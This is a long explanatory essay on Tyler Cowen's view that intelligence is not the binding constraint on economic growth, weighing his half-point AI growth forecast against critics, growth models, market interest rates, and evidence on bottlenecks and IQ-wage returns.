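# Tyler Cowen's argument that intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth

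## Cowen's claim and his growth forecast

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, a Bloomberg columnist and a co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. He rates current AI systems very highly but expects advanced AI to raise annual US economic growth by only about half a percentage point, from roughly 2% to 2.5%. Some people in the AI industry talk of 10%, 30% or even 100% growth. Cowen argues that an economy depends on many things besides intelligence, and that AI does not supply most of them. In economists' terms, intelligence is not the binding constraint on growth, though this phrase summarizes his view and is not a quotation.

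Suppose a bakery has one oven, which can bake 100 loaves an hour, and each baker can shape 40 loaves an hour. The loaves are the bakery's output, and the bakers, oven and flour are its inputs. The first two bakers each add 40 loaves an hour. The third adds only 20, because the oven is then full, and a fourth adds none. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Here the marginal product of bakers falls from 40 loaves an hour to zero. With three bakers at work, the oven is the binding constraint, the input whose scarcity currently limits output, so a second oven would raise output.

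A country's output is its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Its growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in GDP after subtracting inflation. In terms of the bakery example, Cowen's view is that AI will add millions of bakers while the number of ovens grows slowly.

### What Cowen has said since 2023

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, Cowen gave his "best guess", stressing "guess", that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. Some analysts had suggested that AI might let the economy grow by 30% a year. Cowen argued that once intelligence is easier to access, "the remaining constraints will matter all the more." He cited the Industrial Revolution, which transformed living standards even though British growth averaged only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and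 about 2.4% in its strongest period, 1831 to 1873. Each step had to wait for others. A steel factory might need a railroad nearby, for example, and a railroad needs agreement on gauges. He also observed that the talent of Korea, China and India had joined the world economy without visibly raising American growth.

In an interview recorded at the 2024 Progress Conference and released on 9 January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Cowen on why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more. Cowen first answered that much of the economy will use AI badly. He guessed that government consumption makes up 18% of the American economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that nonprofits bring the total to about half. He thought better rivals would need perhaps 30 years to replace these institutions. He also argued more generally that if an economy has five factors of production and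 gains a great deal of one of them, intelligence, the other four constrain growth more and additional intelligence is worth less. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, he said, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen pointed to the audience and said that people who have raised their children for one kind of world will resist the arrival of another.

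By then the forecast had settled at "something like half a percentage point a year". Cowen (2025) made the case in nine points in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a post of 3 February, and called the figure "very much a guess". In his clearest example, AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, but the number of new drugs depends on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them, so faster discovery changes little until approval speeds up. He also cites cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing sectors to take a larger share of spending, and the O-ring model, in which the weakest performer sets a team's productivity.

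In July 2025 Cowen gave The Economist a short version of this argument, which he reposted on Marginal Revolution in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. He said that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you." The factors he suggested were energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and sluggish institutions.

Cowen's forecast has not changed in 2026. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of a January interview, reports that he kept half a point of extra growth as his central forecast and allowed that a full point was possible. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reports the same increase, from 2% to 2.5%, from his keynote at the Sana AI Summit in New York on 21 May. Cowen told that audience that 40% to 50% of GDP would be "very slow to adjust". He also said that the extra half point would be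 enough to bring the federal debt, then $39 trillion, to a manageable level. In January, according to the digest, he had thought that half a point would leave the debt on a knife edge.

Cowen has narrowed his 2023 range to its upper end and kept his forecast there through three years of rapid progress in AI. This is consistent with his argument. If other inputs hold the economy back, better models add to an input that isn't the constraint, and news of them should hardly change the forecast. New capabilities, the evidence AI researchers find most striking, therefore have almost no bearing on his position.

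### The argument in premises

The statements reduce to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Output needs several inputs, such as intelligence, energy, data, equipment, official approval and the cooperation of the people involved, and these replace each other poorly.
2. AI multiplies one of them, intelligence.
3. The other inputs do not rise in step.
4. Each further unit of intelligence therefore adds less to output than the one before.

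Economists call these inputs complementary, meaning that they are worth more together and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If the inputs are complementary and the others lag behind intelligence, Cowen's conclusion follows. Critics mainly dispute the lag, since a capable enough AI might help build power plants, design faster clinical trials or gather its own data.

Cowen's premises indicate the direction of AI's effect on growth but not its size. He comes closest to deriving his forecast when he remarks that about half the economy will adjust slowly. If that half kept growing at 2% and the other half grew at 10%, the whole economy would grow at 6% in the first year. For total growth to be 2.5%, the responsive half could speed up only from 2% to 3%. A slow public sector and health system therefore cannot alone account for the forecast. For the forecast to hold, bottlenecks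 must also severely limit growth in software, manufacturing, finance and the other industries that adopt AI willingly, and Cowen supports this part only with examples and his own judgment. He also warns in the 2025 post that the standard growth models will not give reliable answers about AI.

Cowen's argument does not depend on AI being weak. He writes that his optimism about the technology matches the weighted average of what he hears from people who work on it. In the Patel interview, he expected AI systems to be both smart and conscientious, and said he would not be shocked if one regularly beat human experts on hard economics questions in under three years. By July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed by the original definition of the term. The same summary gives his half point as a quarterly figure,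 which conflicts with his own writing and looks like a mistake. He also accepts that AI will transform the world, but over decades. He expects a drug that might have taken 20 years to take 10, and thinks cures for most cancers might arrive in 30 years instead of 70 or 80.

### What half a percentage point amounts to

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the rate becomes a large difference in the level. After 40 years at 2% an economy is 2.21 times its original size. At 2.5% it is 2.69 times, which is about 22% larger:

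(1.025 / 1.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.22

An economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% is half a percent larger after one year and about 5% larger after ten. Cowen made the same point in his column with American income per head, then close to $80,000. Fifty years of growth at 2% would raise it to almost $215,000, and at 2.5% to almost $275,000. He can therefore hold both that AI will change everything and that people who do not follow the subject closely may not notice much in any given year.

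Other forecasts are well above his. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas collect predictions from the AI industry: 10% to 15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% and beyond from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and doublings from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Both economists think an explosion of capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. That is close to Cowen's view, but the baseline they find reasonable is 4% to 5%. This is 2 to 3 percentage points above a 2% trend, a boost four to six times the size of his. The economist Diane Coyle quotes Anthropic's published scenarios in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Growth is 2.4% a year in the "modest" case, which is close to Cowen's forecast, 5.4% in the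 "substantial" case and 15.4% in the "extreme" case.

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Years to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Cowen's baseline | 35 | 1.22 |
| 2.5% | Cowen's forecast with AI | 28 | 1.28 |
| 4.5% | Middle of the range in Moll and Imas | 16 | 1.55 |
| 15.4% | Anthropic's "extreme" scenario | 5 | 4.19 |
| 20% | Patel's question to Cowen | 4 | 6.19 |

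Cowen likes to say that he sides with the experts, and in the interview he named the growth economist Charles (Chad) Jones as one who did not predict very rapid growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a paper from the summer of 2026 in which Jones still expects only a modest addition to total growth in the medium term, even though he expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very fast. But when Patel pointed out that a tenfold rise in population would produce explosive growth in Jones's model, Cowen rejected the model as "far too much a one-factor model". Because Cowen accepts Jones's forecast but rejects the reasoning behind it, their agreement supports his view less than it first appears to.

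### Slow diffusion

Cowen also has support for his number that does not rest on the premises about scarce inputs. One source is the history of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households after its invention. He writes that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect, and that electricity "arguably took up to forty years". He thinks AI will spread faster than that. He cites no particular study for these claims and refers readers to an AI research tool for the literature.

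Cowen also points out that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet growth has seldom been far from 2% a year, through electrification, depression and world war. He admits that he cannot model this satisfactorily, but takes it as a warning against any forecast very far from 2%. Patel's counterexample is China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping came to power. Cowen answers that China started from an income of around $200 a head. A poor country can copy what richer ones have already worked out, so China's record does not show that the richest economies could grow that fast. But Cowen's answer does not rebut the evidence from China that institutions and infrastructure can change quickly when the returns are high enough.

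Patel returned to the subject in December 2025 and gave a different explanation for the slow adoption of AI, that the models still lack capabilities the work requires. He argued that firms already accept the risk and expense of hiring strangers, so they would have every reason to take on an AI that could do a person's whole job. If they hold back, the most likely cause is that the AI can't do it. In Patel's view, intelligence, broadly understood, is still the scarce input, and the lag that Cowen attributes to institutions should shrink as the models improve.

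If Patel is right, adoption should jump when models gain the missing skills, in universities and hospitals too, whereas if Cowen is right, a faculty committee will be as slow to adopt an excellent model as a mediocre one. The evidence so far is consistent with both explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

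### Market prices

Cowen also relies on financial markets. In the interview he called interest rates and stock prices "startlingly normal", and he repeated the point in the 2025 post, adding that traders know about AI. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, contains the fullest version of this reasoning. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the information available to investors.

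Their subject is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Savings become scarce, and the real rate rises. The expectation of human extinction would have the same effect, since nobody would be left to spend the savings. A standard formula expresses the link:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the expected growth rate, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year American bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly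 wrong.

Under Cowen's own forecast, the real interest rate given by the formula rises from 3% to 3.5%. Many other things move interest rates by that much, so calm markets are decent evidence against explosive growth but very weak evidence that growth will rise by half a percentage point rather than one or two.

Real interest rates have also risen since Cowen's interview with Patel. The best gauge of them is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices. The 30-year yield was 2.31% on 21 November 2024, between the interview's recording and its release, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. By mid-July 2026 it had reached 3.05%. *3% Real TIPS Yields* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that this was the highest since the Treasury reintroduced the bond in 2010,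 though below the peak of 4.40% between 1998 and 2001. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives the 10-year yield as 2.95% on 3 December 2026. That is 1.35 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If σ is 1 and nothing else has changed, investors now expect growth to be 1.35 points faster than they did then, nearly three times the boost Cowen predicts.

The rise in 10-year rates since February 2026 has several possible causes. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that it is mostly a rise in real rates, so higher expected inflation cannot be the main cause. The economist John Cochrane, in Freedom Frequency's *What Surging Interest Rates Are Telling Us*, considers persistent inflation, expected tightening by the Federal Reserve, a return to historically normal real rates and concern about government debt. A Reuters columnist describes a growing consensus that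 AI will raise the neutral real rate, the one at which the economy is in balance, through heavy investment and faster productivity growth. Nobody has yet separated these causes convincingly, but the rate remains far below 31%, and also below the 5% to 6% that the same formula gives for growth of 4% to 5%.

Theorists have begun to question the formula too. Society Speaks' *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model in which people differ from one another and AI that automates most human labor can lower interest rates while growth accelerates dramatically. If that model is right, low rates would not be evidence against fast growth.

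Stock prices are even less useful for predicting growth because, as Chow and colleagues explain, faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the net effect on share prices can go either way. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to name investments that follow from their views. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the advice he got from such people was mostly bullish, "buy Nvidia" for example, and paid off well. That success shows foresight about one industry, but it is little evidence of how fast the whole economy will grow.

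### American growth and productivity in 2026

Recent growth looks strong. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. Productivity (output per hour worked) in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The gap between 4.3% and 2% is not a good measure of AI's contribution, because one quarter is a short time and data center construction counts toward GDP whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. They attribute most of the pickup in productivity growth in recent years to factors that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely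 and that most of the transition is ahead, and Cowen and many of his critics would say roughly the same.

A rise in output can also be hard to interpret, according to New York Fed economists writing in Liberty Street Economics (2026). AI may have raised the economy's potential output, so that actual output is catching up with it, or potential output may be unchanged and the economy is overheating. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity so far range from values that fit the first explanation to values that fit the second.

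Confirming a forecast as small as Cowen's would take a long time even with clean data. If annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and each year is independent of the last, the uncertainty in an n-year average is 2/√n points. A half-point difference would be twice that uncertainty only after 64 years. Refuting him could be much faster. Under the same assumptions, if growth averaged 5% over a decade, it would exceed his 2.5% by almost four times the uncertainty in a ten-year average.

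## How scarce complements limit the value of more intelligence

The value of extra intelligence depends on how well it can replace whatever remains scarce. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else a firm uses. If the elasticity is 2, the firm uses 2% more intelligence relative to its other inputs and spends a larger share of its budget on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm uses only 0.5% more, and the share falls. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are strong complements, and a scarce input can cap output no matter how much the firm has of the others.

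### A worked example

Call the amount of intelligence I and the amount of everything else X, and set both to 1 today. If the two carry equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, output Y is

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/X)

Suppose output is Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/X), where I is intelligence, X is its complements, and both start at 1. This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If intelligence rises tenfold and X stays the same, output rises from 1 to 1.82. A thousandfold rise brings output to just under 2, which no further increase in intelligence can exceed because 0.5/X stays at 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.5√I + 0.5√X)², and the same thousandfold rise brings output to about 266.

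| Elasticity of substitution | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 1,000 | Output with unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | no ceiling |

The marginal product of intelligence falls even when the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and everything else (X) is 2, but only from 0.5 toward 0.25. At an elasticity of 0.5, the case that illustrates Cowen's argument, it drops to 0.017 by the time intelligence has risen tenfold, while the marginal product of X climbs from 0.5 to 1.65. At that point, 10% more intelligence adds 0.8% to output, while 10% more X adds 9%.

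The ceiling on output also rises with X, the inputs other than intelligence. If intelligence rises a thousandfold and X rises tenfold, output is 19.8, compared with 2 if only intelligence rises. Someone who accepts the low elasticity can still expect very large gains if AI helps supply more of the scarce inputs.

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which treats production as a long list of tasks. A machine can replace a person completely within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, and they set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They regard estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper bound on their own figure. They also point to computers, which fit the pattern that an elasticity below 1 predicts. The share of American business income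 that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

This is good evidence about computers, but AI may differ in an important way. As Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. That decision also takes intelligence. If AI takes it over, the task moves from X to I, and the ceiling rises even though the elasticity between tasks has not changed.

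Critics have also accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. They say he assumes a fixed demand for thinking, when people would find new uses for intelligence as it got cheaper. This criticism fails against the formula, in which more intelligence always adds to output, though by less and less. It works better against the assumption that the elasticity and X stay the same, because people could use cheap intelligence to find ways around whatever is scarce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a set pattern. Coey argues that in practice firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. But firms had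 that incentive throughout the computer age too, and the income share of computers still fell.

### A ceiling on output is not a limit on growth

A ceiling of 2 limits how far output can rise, but the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Doubling over 10 years means growth of 7.2% a year, and doubling over 30 years means 2.3%, on top of whatever growth the economy would have had anyway. Once intelligence is abundant, output is close to 2X and grows only as fast as X does. So if X grows slowly, complementary inputs can rule out lasting explosive growth and still allow what would look like a decade-long boom.

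At half a percentage point a year, a doubling takes 139 years. Cowen's forecast therefore holds only if the ceiling is well below a doubling, the transition is very slow, or there is some combination of the two.

Jones gives a reason to expect a low ceiling. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and he calculates that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. His economy consists of weak links, essential tasks whose low output limits the total, and an infinite amount of one task raises GDP only by about that task's share. The general rule for an input that becomes unlimited is

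ceiling = 1 / (1 − s)^(e/(1 − e))

where s is the input's present share of GDP and e is the elasticity, which must be below 1. With s = 0.02 and e = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.02, which matches Jones's result. With s = 0.5 it is the 2 of the worked example.

The software figure leaves out AI's effects on the other 98% of the economy, so it doesn't estimate AI's total effect. In a broader calculation from the same essay, which Conversable Economist describes as purely illustrative, AI replaces all cognitive labor, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The rule above gives a gain of 19% when the elasticity is 0.2, 35% when it is 0.3 and 100% when it is 0.5. Economists know the elasticity only roughly, and modest differences in it change the result from a small gain to a doubling of GDP.

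A 19% gain spread over 35 years adds half a percentage point a year to growth. This is about as close as a formal model comes to Cowen's forecast, though he does not derive it this way. The match requires a lower elasticity than Jones and Tonetti use and a transition that lasts a generation. The same gain spread over ten years would add 1.8 points a year.

Cowen argues that slow, scarce complements limit the value of more intelligence, citing cost disease, the O-ring model and the delays that people and laws impose. He presents these as versions of one problem, but they work differently, and a stronger AI would affect some more than others.

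### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol's standard example is the string quartet. A factory worker produces far more than a century ago, but a quartet still needs four players and the same number of minutes to play a piece. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay must keep up with pay elsewhere, and concerts become more expensive. If people keep buying them, the slow sector takes a growing share of spending. This slows total growth, which is the average of the sectors' growth rates weighted by their shares of spending. If half of all spending goes to a sector that grows 10% a year and the rest does not grow, the economy grows 5%. When the fast sector's share falls to a tenth, the economy grows 1%.

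Coey (2025) works through the extreme case, in which an economy makes only houses and code, people want them in equal amounts, and productivity rises only in coding. Workers start out evenly split between the two sectors. As coders become more productive, workers move into building, until almost everyone builds houses. By then, output has nearly doubled and growth has fallen to zero.

Patel objected that the mechanism assumes a limited number of workers. With AI, he said, every barbershop could have 1,000 times as many, so a boom at Google would not make barbers scarce. Cowen replied that cost disease is only one instance of his general argument about scarce inputs. This reply abandons Baumol's mechanism, because competition for staff no longer drives up the price of a haircut if machines can cut hair. The shop still needs premises and customers, but cost disease does not show whether those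 are scarce enough to hold back a whole economy.

Cowen's own examples also differ from Baumol's. A quartet cannot play with fewer musicians, but a university or a government office could often use AI and chooses not to. Cowen suggests that optimists sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting. His argument here is about how institutions behave, and a change of management or a new competitor could overcome their resistance.

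Coey mainly objects to what people infer from cost disease. Growth can fall toward zero because the fast sector's products have become so cheap that people spend hardly anything on them, as happened with artificial light. People may then be far richer than one would guess from the growth rate. This does not refute Cowen, who forecasts measured growth and expects AI to transform the world anyway. The objection is also limited, because people in the example of houses and code end up with at most twice as much of each. Growth and living standards diverge mainly when statisticians miss better quality and new products, or when people's spending patterns change as they grow richer.

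Coey's other point, that innovation changes how easily one product can replace another, does more to weaken the forecast. Recordings became a close substitute for the live quartet, as Baumol acknowledged in 1967, and productivity in supplying music rose sharply. If AI tutors replace some lectures in the same way, productivity growth in education need not stay slow, even if universities never change. Demand for live human contact would limit this substitution, but nobody knows how large that demand is.

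### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer published this model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires many tasks, and its value depends on their qualities multiplied together. If a team performs each of ten tasks at 90% of perfection, the product is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its maximum value. If AI then performs nine of the tasks perfectly, the value rises to 90% and stays there until someone improves the tenth.

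In this example, AI multiplies the value of the product by 2.6, which is a large gain. Cowen relies on a stricter version, in which the worst performer alone determines the result, so perfecting the other nine tasks adds nothing. He gives the example of basketball, where opponents can keep passing to whichever player the weakest defender is guarding. Cowen expects humans to be the weakest members of teams that include AI, so he thinks the extra intelligence of a better model "largely will be wasted". The gains depend greatly on whether a given job is more like Kremer's multiplication or Cowen's basketball team, and Cowen does not say how common each kind is.

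Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations that don't require the machine to work with people. This exception could grow, because humans can be the weak link only while they still do some of the tasks. Jones contrasts radiologists, who do much more than read scans and whose numbers and pay have risen, with Uber drivers, whose whole job a self-driving car can take over. In the ten-task example, an AI that also took over the last task would remove the limit. Jones therefore expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

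### Drug approval and other slow steps

In Cowen's example, the number of good drug ideas increases tenfold but the rate of approval stays the same. The limit is one step in a sequence, and doesn't involve wages or teamwork. Its effect depends on whether that step has a fixed capacity or just takes a long time.

If a regulator can approve only 50 drugs a year, ten times as many candidates will still yield 50 drugs, although these should be better because companies can submit the best ones. If instead each drug must spend eight years in trials but any number can be tested at once, the full tenfold increase reaches patients eight years late. A fixed delay therefore only postpones growth, while a fixed capacity restrains it for as long as the limit lasts. Cowen's wording, about the rate of approval, describes a capacity limit, but much of what people dislike about drug development is delay.

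Patel replied that AI would supply the missing diligence as well as the ideas. If a company needs to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, he argued, AI will write the best report the agency has ever seen. Cowen answered that the company would still face clinical trials and regulation at the end of the process. Such a report would shorten the paperwork, but it would not make patients respond to treatment any sooner.

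In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei takes an approach close to Cowen's. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists what may limit them: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Amodei expects these limits to bind tightly at first but, unlike Cowen, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them later, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or by designing better trials. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

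Better drugs would ease the bottleneck in clinical trials without any change in the law, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But a trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign of the drug's effect and regulators choose to accept it instead. Amodei's argument is strongest for technical obstacles and much weaker where people do not want the change. Cowen expects such opposition to grow as the effects of AI become visible.

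### Bottlenecks in software and science

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, tracking both over the following months. Adopting all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%.

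The two ends of that range cover slightly different tools. Unsupervised agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the researchers report no effect of these agents on releases. Without these agents, commits rise by about 140%, still far more than 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which is even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti assume. When they calculate how gains pass from stage to stage, they hold human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which would loosen the constraint.

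The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to find good ones, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data. Counting releases also misses improvements within each release, and the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

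*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, with ideas now arriving faster than many laboratories can test them.

Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory used to have 100 ideas a year and test them all, and now has 180 and tests 130, its backlog grows by 50 a year while its results rise by 30%. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions. Neither study measures AI's effect on economic growth, and neither can show how long a bottleneck will last once firms and laboratories have had years to hire reviewers, build equipment or redesign their work.

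The studies also don't settle why the later stages are slow. Cowen blames people and institutions. But Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the science study, told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery is still held back by the kinds of task that "AI may not yet be very good at". His explanation is closer to Patel's account of slow adoption.

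## What past growth in human talent shows

Software teams and laboratories have had capable AI for only a few years, too short a time to show what abundant intelligence does to a whole economy. Cowen also draws on older evidence, including the arrival of talent from Korea, China and India in the world economy. In a 2023 column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, he noted that American growth was higher on average in the 1960s, before most of that talent arrived, than in recent times. His other examples are the lack of clean water in much of Africa, Renaissance Florence, which achieved so much with about 60,000 people, and the small effect of IQ on wages.

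### Three meanings of intelligence

These examples concern different kinds of ability. In the wage data, intelligence means IQ, a score on tests of reasoning. Cowen explains success by a bundle of traits. He told Patel that very successful people rate an eight or nine out of ten in eight or nine areas, are off the scale in one, and have a lot of determination. "It's the bundle," he said, "and the bundles are scarce." Intelligence can also mean a society's whole capacity to reach its goals, including the competence of its firms, courts and public agencies.

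If intelligence means IQ, output depends on much else besides, because a brilliant person who never finishes anything produces little. But Cowen expects AI systems to be conscientious as well as smart, so it is hard to maintain that AI would multiply only IQ. That is a large concession, because people who are strong in many traits at once are rare. If nine traits were unrelated, only one person in a billion would be in the top tenth for all nine. Real traits tend to go together, so the combination is less rare than that, but still rare enough to be valuable. An AI that had it would supply something Cowen himself calls scarce. His argument would then have to rest on inputs other than workers' traits, such as energy, clinical trials and public consent.

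The example of clean water also depends on the definition of intelligence. The people who run African water systems already know enough about pumps and chlorine, which supports Cowen's premise that technical knowledge cannot replace money, maintenance and working government. On the broadest definition, however, a country that cannot deliver the water its people want is short of intelligence. An AI system that could run a water company's billing, repairs and purchasing might provide a great deal of the missing capacity if the government let it, while one that only answered engineering questions would add almost nothing.

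### IQ and wages

Cowen's wage argument is about IQ in the narrow sense. In a competitive labor market, firms pay workers roughly their marginal product, so if IQ added much to output, people with high scores should earn far more than others. Cowen told Patel that the returns to IQ are "amazingly low". In his 2025 post, he called the link between IQ and wages "quite modest" and inferred that more IQ in the system would not raise productivity dramatically.

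In his Bloomberg column *Studies are showing that IQ doesn't guarantee wealth*, Cowen cites a study which found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of IQ is associated with 10% to 16% more pay. That is a gap of about 20 IQ points, so ten points correspond to roughly 5% to 8% more pay. Another study put the chief executives of large Swedish companies at the 83rd percentile on average, which is well above the middle but hardly exceptional.

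The column also drew on a study of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found a strong overall relationship between ability and wages, but average ability stopped rising above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected social background and accumulated advantage to matter more than ability among the most successful, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) quoted the view that luck probably plays a major role.

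The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ran nearly the same analysis on Finnish conscripts and found a similar curve for the lower 90% of earners, but among the top tenth, average ability rose more and more steeply with earnings. Terviö considered differences in how the two countries record income and in how seriously young men took the test as possible explanations, but called the discrepancy a mystery. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found the same steepening in Norway as in Finland, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country.

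Cowen quoted the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) and remarked that he and Daniel Gross had similarly claimed in their book *Talent* that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. Later that year he told Patel that IQ is "not actually that important". The two statements are compatible if high intelligence is necessary at the top but far from sufficient. That reading fits the bundle much better than it fits the idea that extra IQ is nearly worthless.

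The Swedish study also groups people the wrong way for Cowen's question, which is how more ability affects pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by wage and compared the groups' ability. When Terviö instead grouped people by ability and compared their wages, earnings rose all the way up the ability scale, slightly more steeply near the top. The effect is still moderate. Cowen notes that Finns in the 99th percentile for IQ reach, on average, only the 70th percentile for income.

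Other traits matter about as much. The Finnish army also gives a personality test, and its scores rise with earnings in almost the same pattern as the cognitive scores, although the correlation between the two tests is only 0.41. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) also finds that cognitive ability and conscientiousness both lead to more education and to high-paying jobs. So the wage data are good evidence for Cowen's point that success takes more than IQ, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has the other traits too.

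### What wages leave out

A wage reflects what a worker is worth to an employer, but most of the benefit of a new idea goes to other people. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make a product can set its price somewhat above the new cost and keep the difference as extra profit. That margin shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the method. Using data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gain in the first year and that this share shrinks by some 20% a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2% of its value to society, with estimates from 1.3% to 3.3%.

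If an invention is worth $100 million to society, the innovating firms make about $2.2 million from it and customers get nearly all the rest. IQ could therefore matter a great deal for economic growth while adding little to anybody's salary. Terviö cites evidence that it matters for invention. About 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on the visual reasoning part of the test are inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

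This estimate does not justify multiplying the IQ premium by 45. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, and firms pay their researchers' salaries before they make any such profit. Most workers don't invent anything, and their wages may be a fair measure of what they contribute. Still, the estimate means that wages are the least accurate measure of contribution in research, the activity through which more intelligence would do most for growth.

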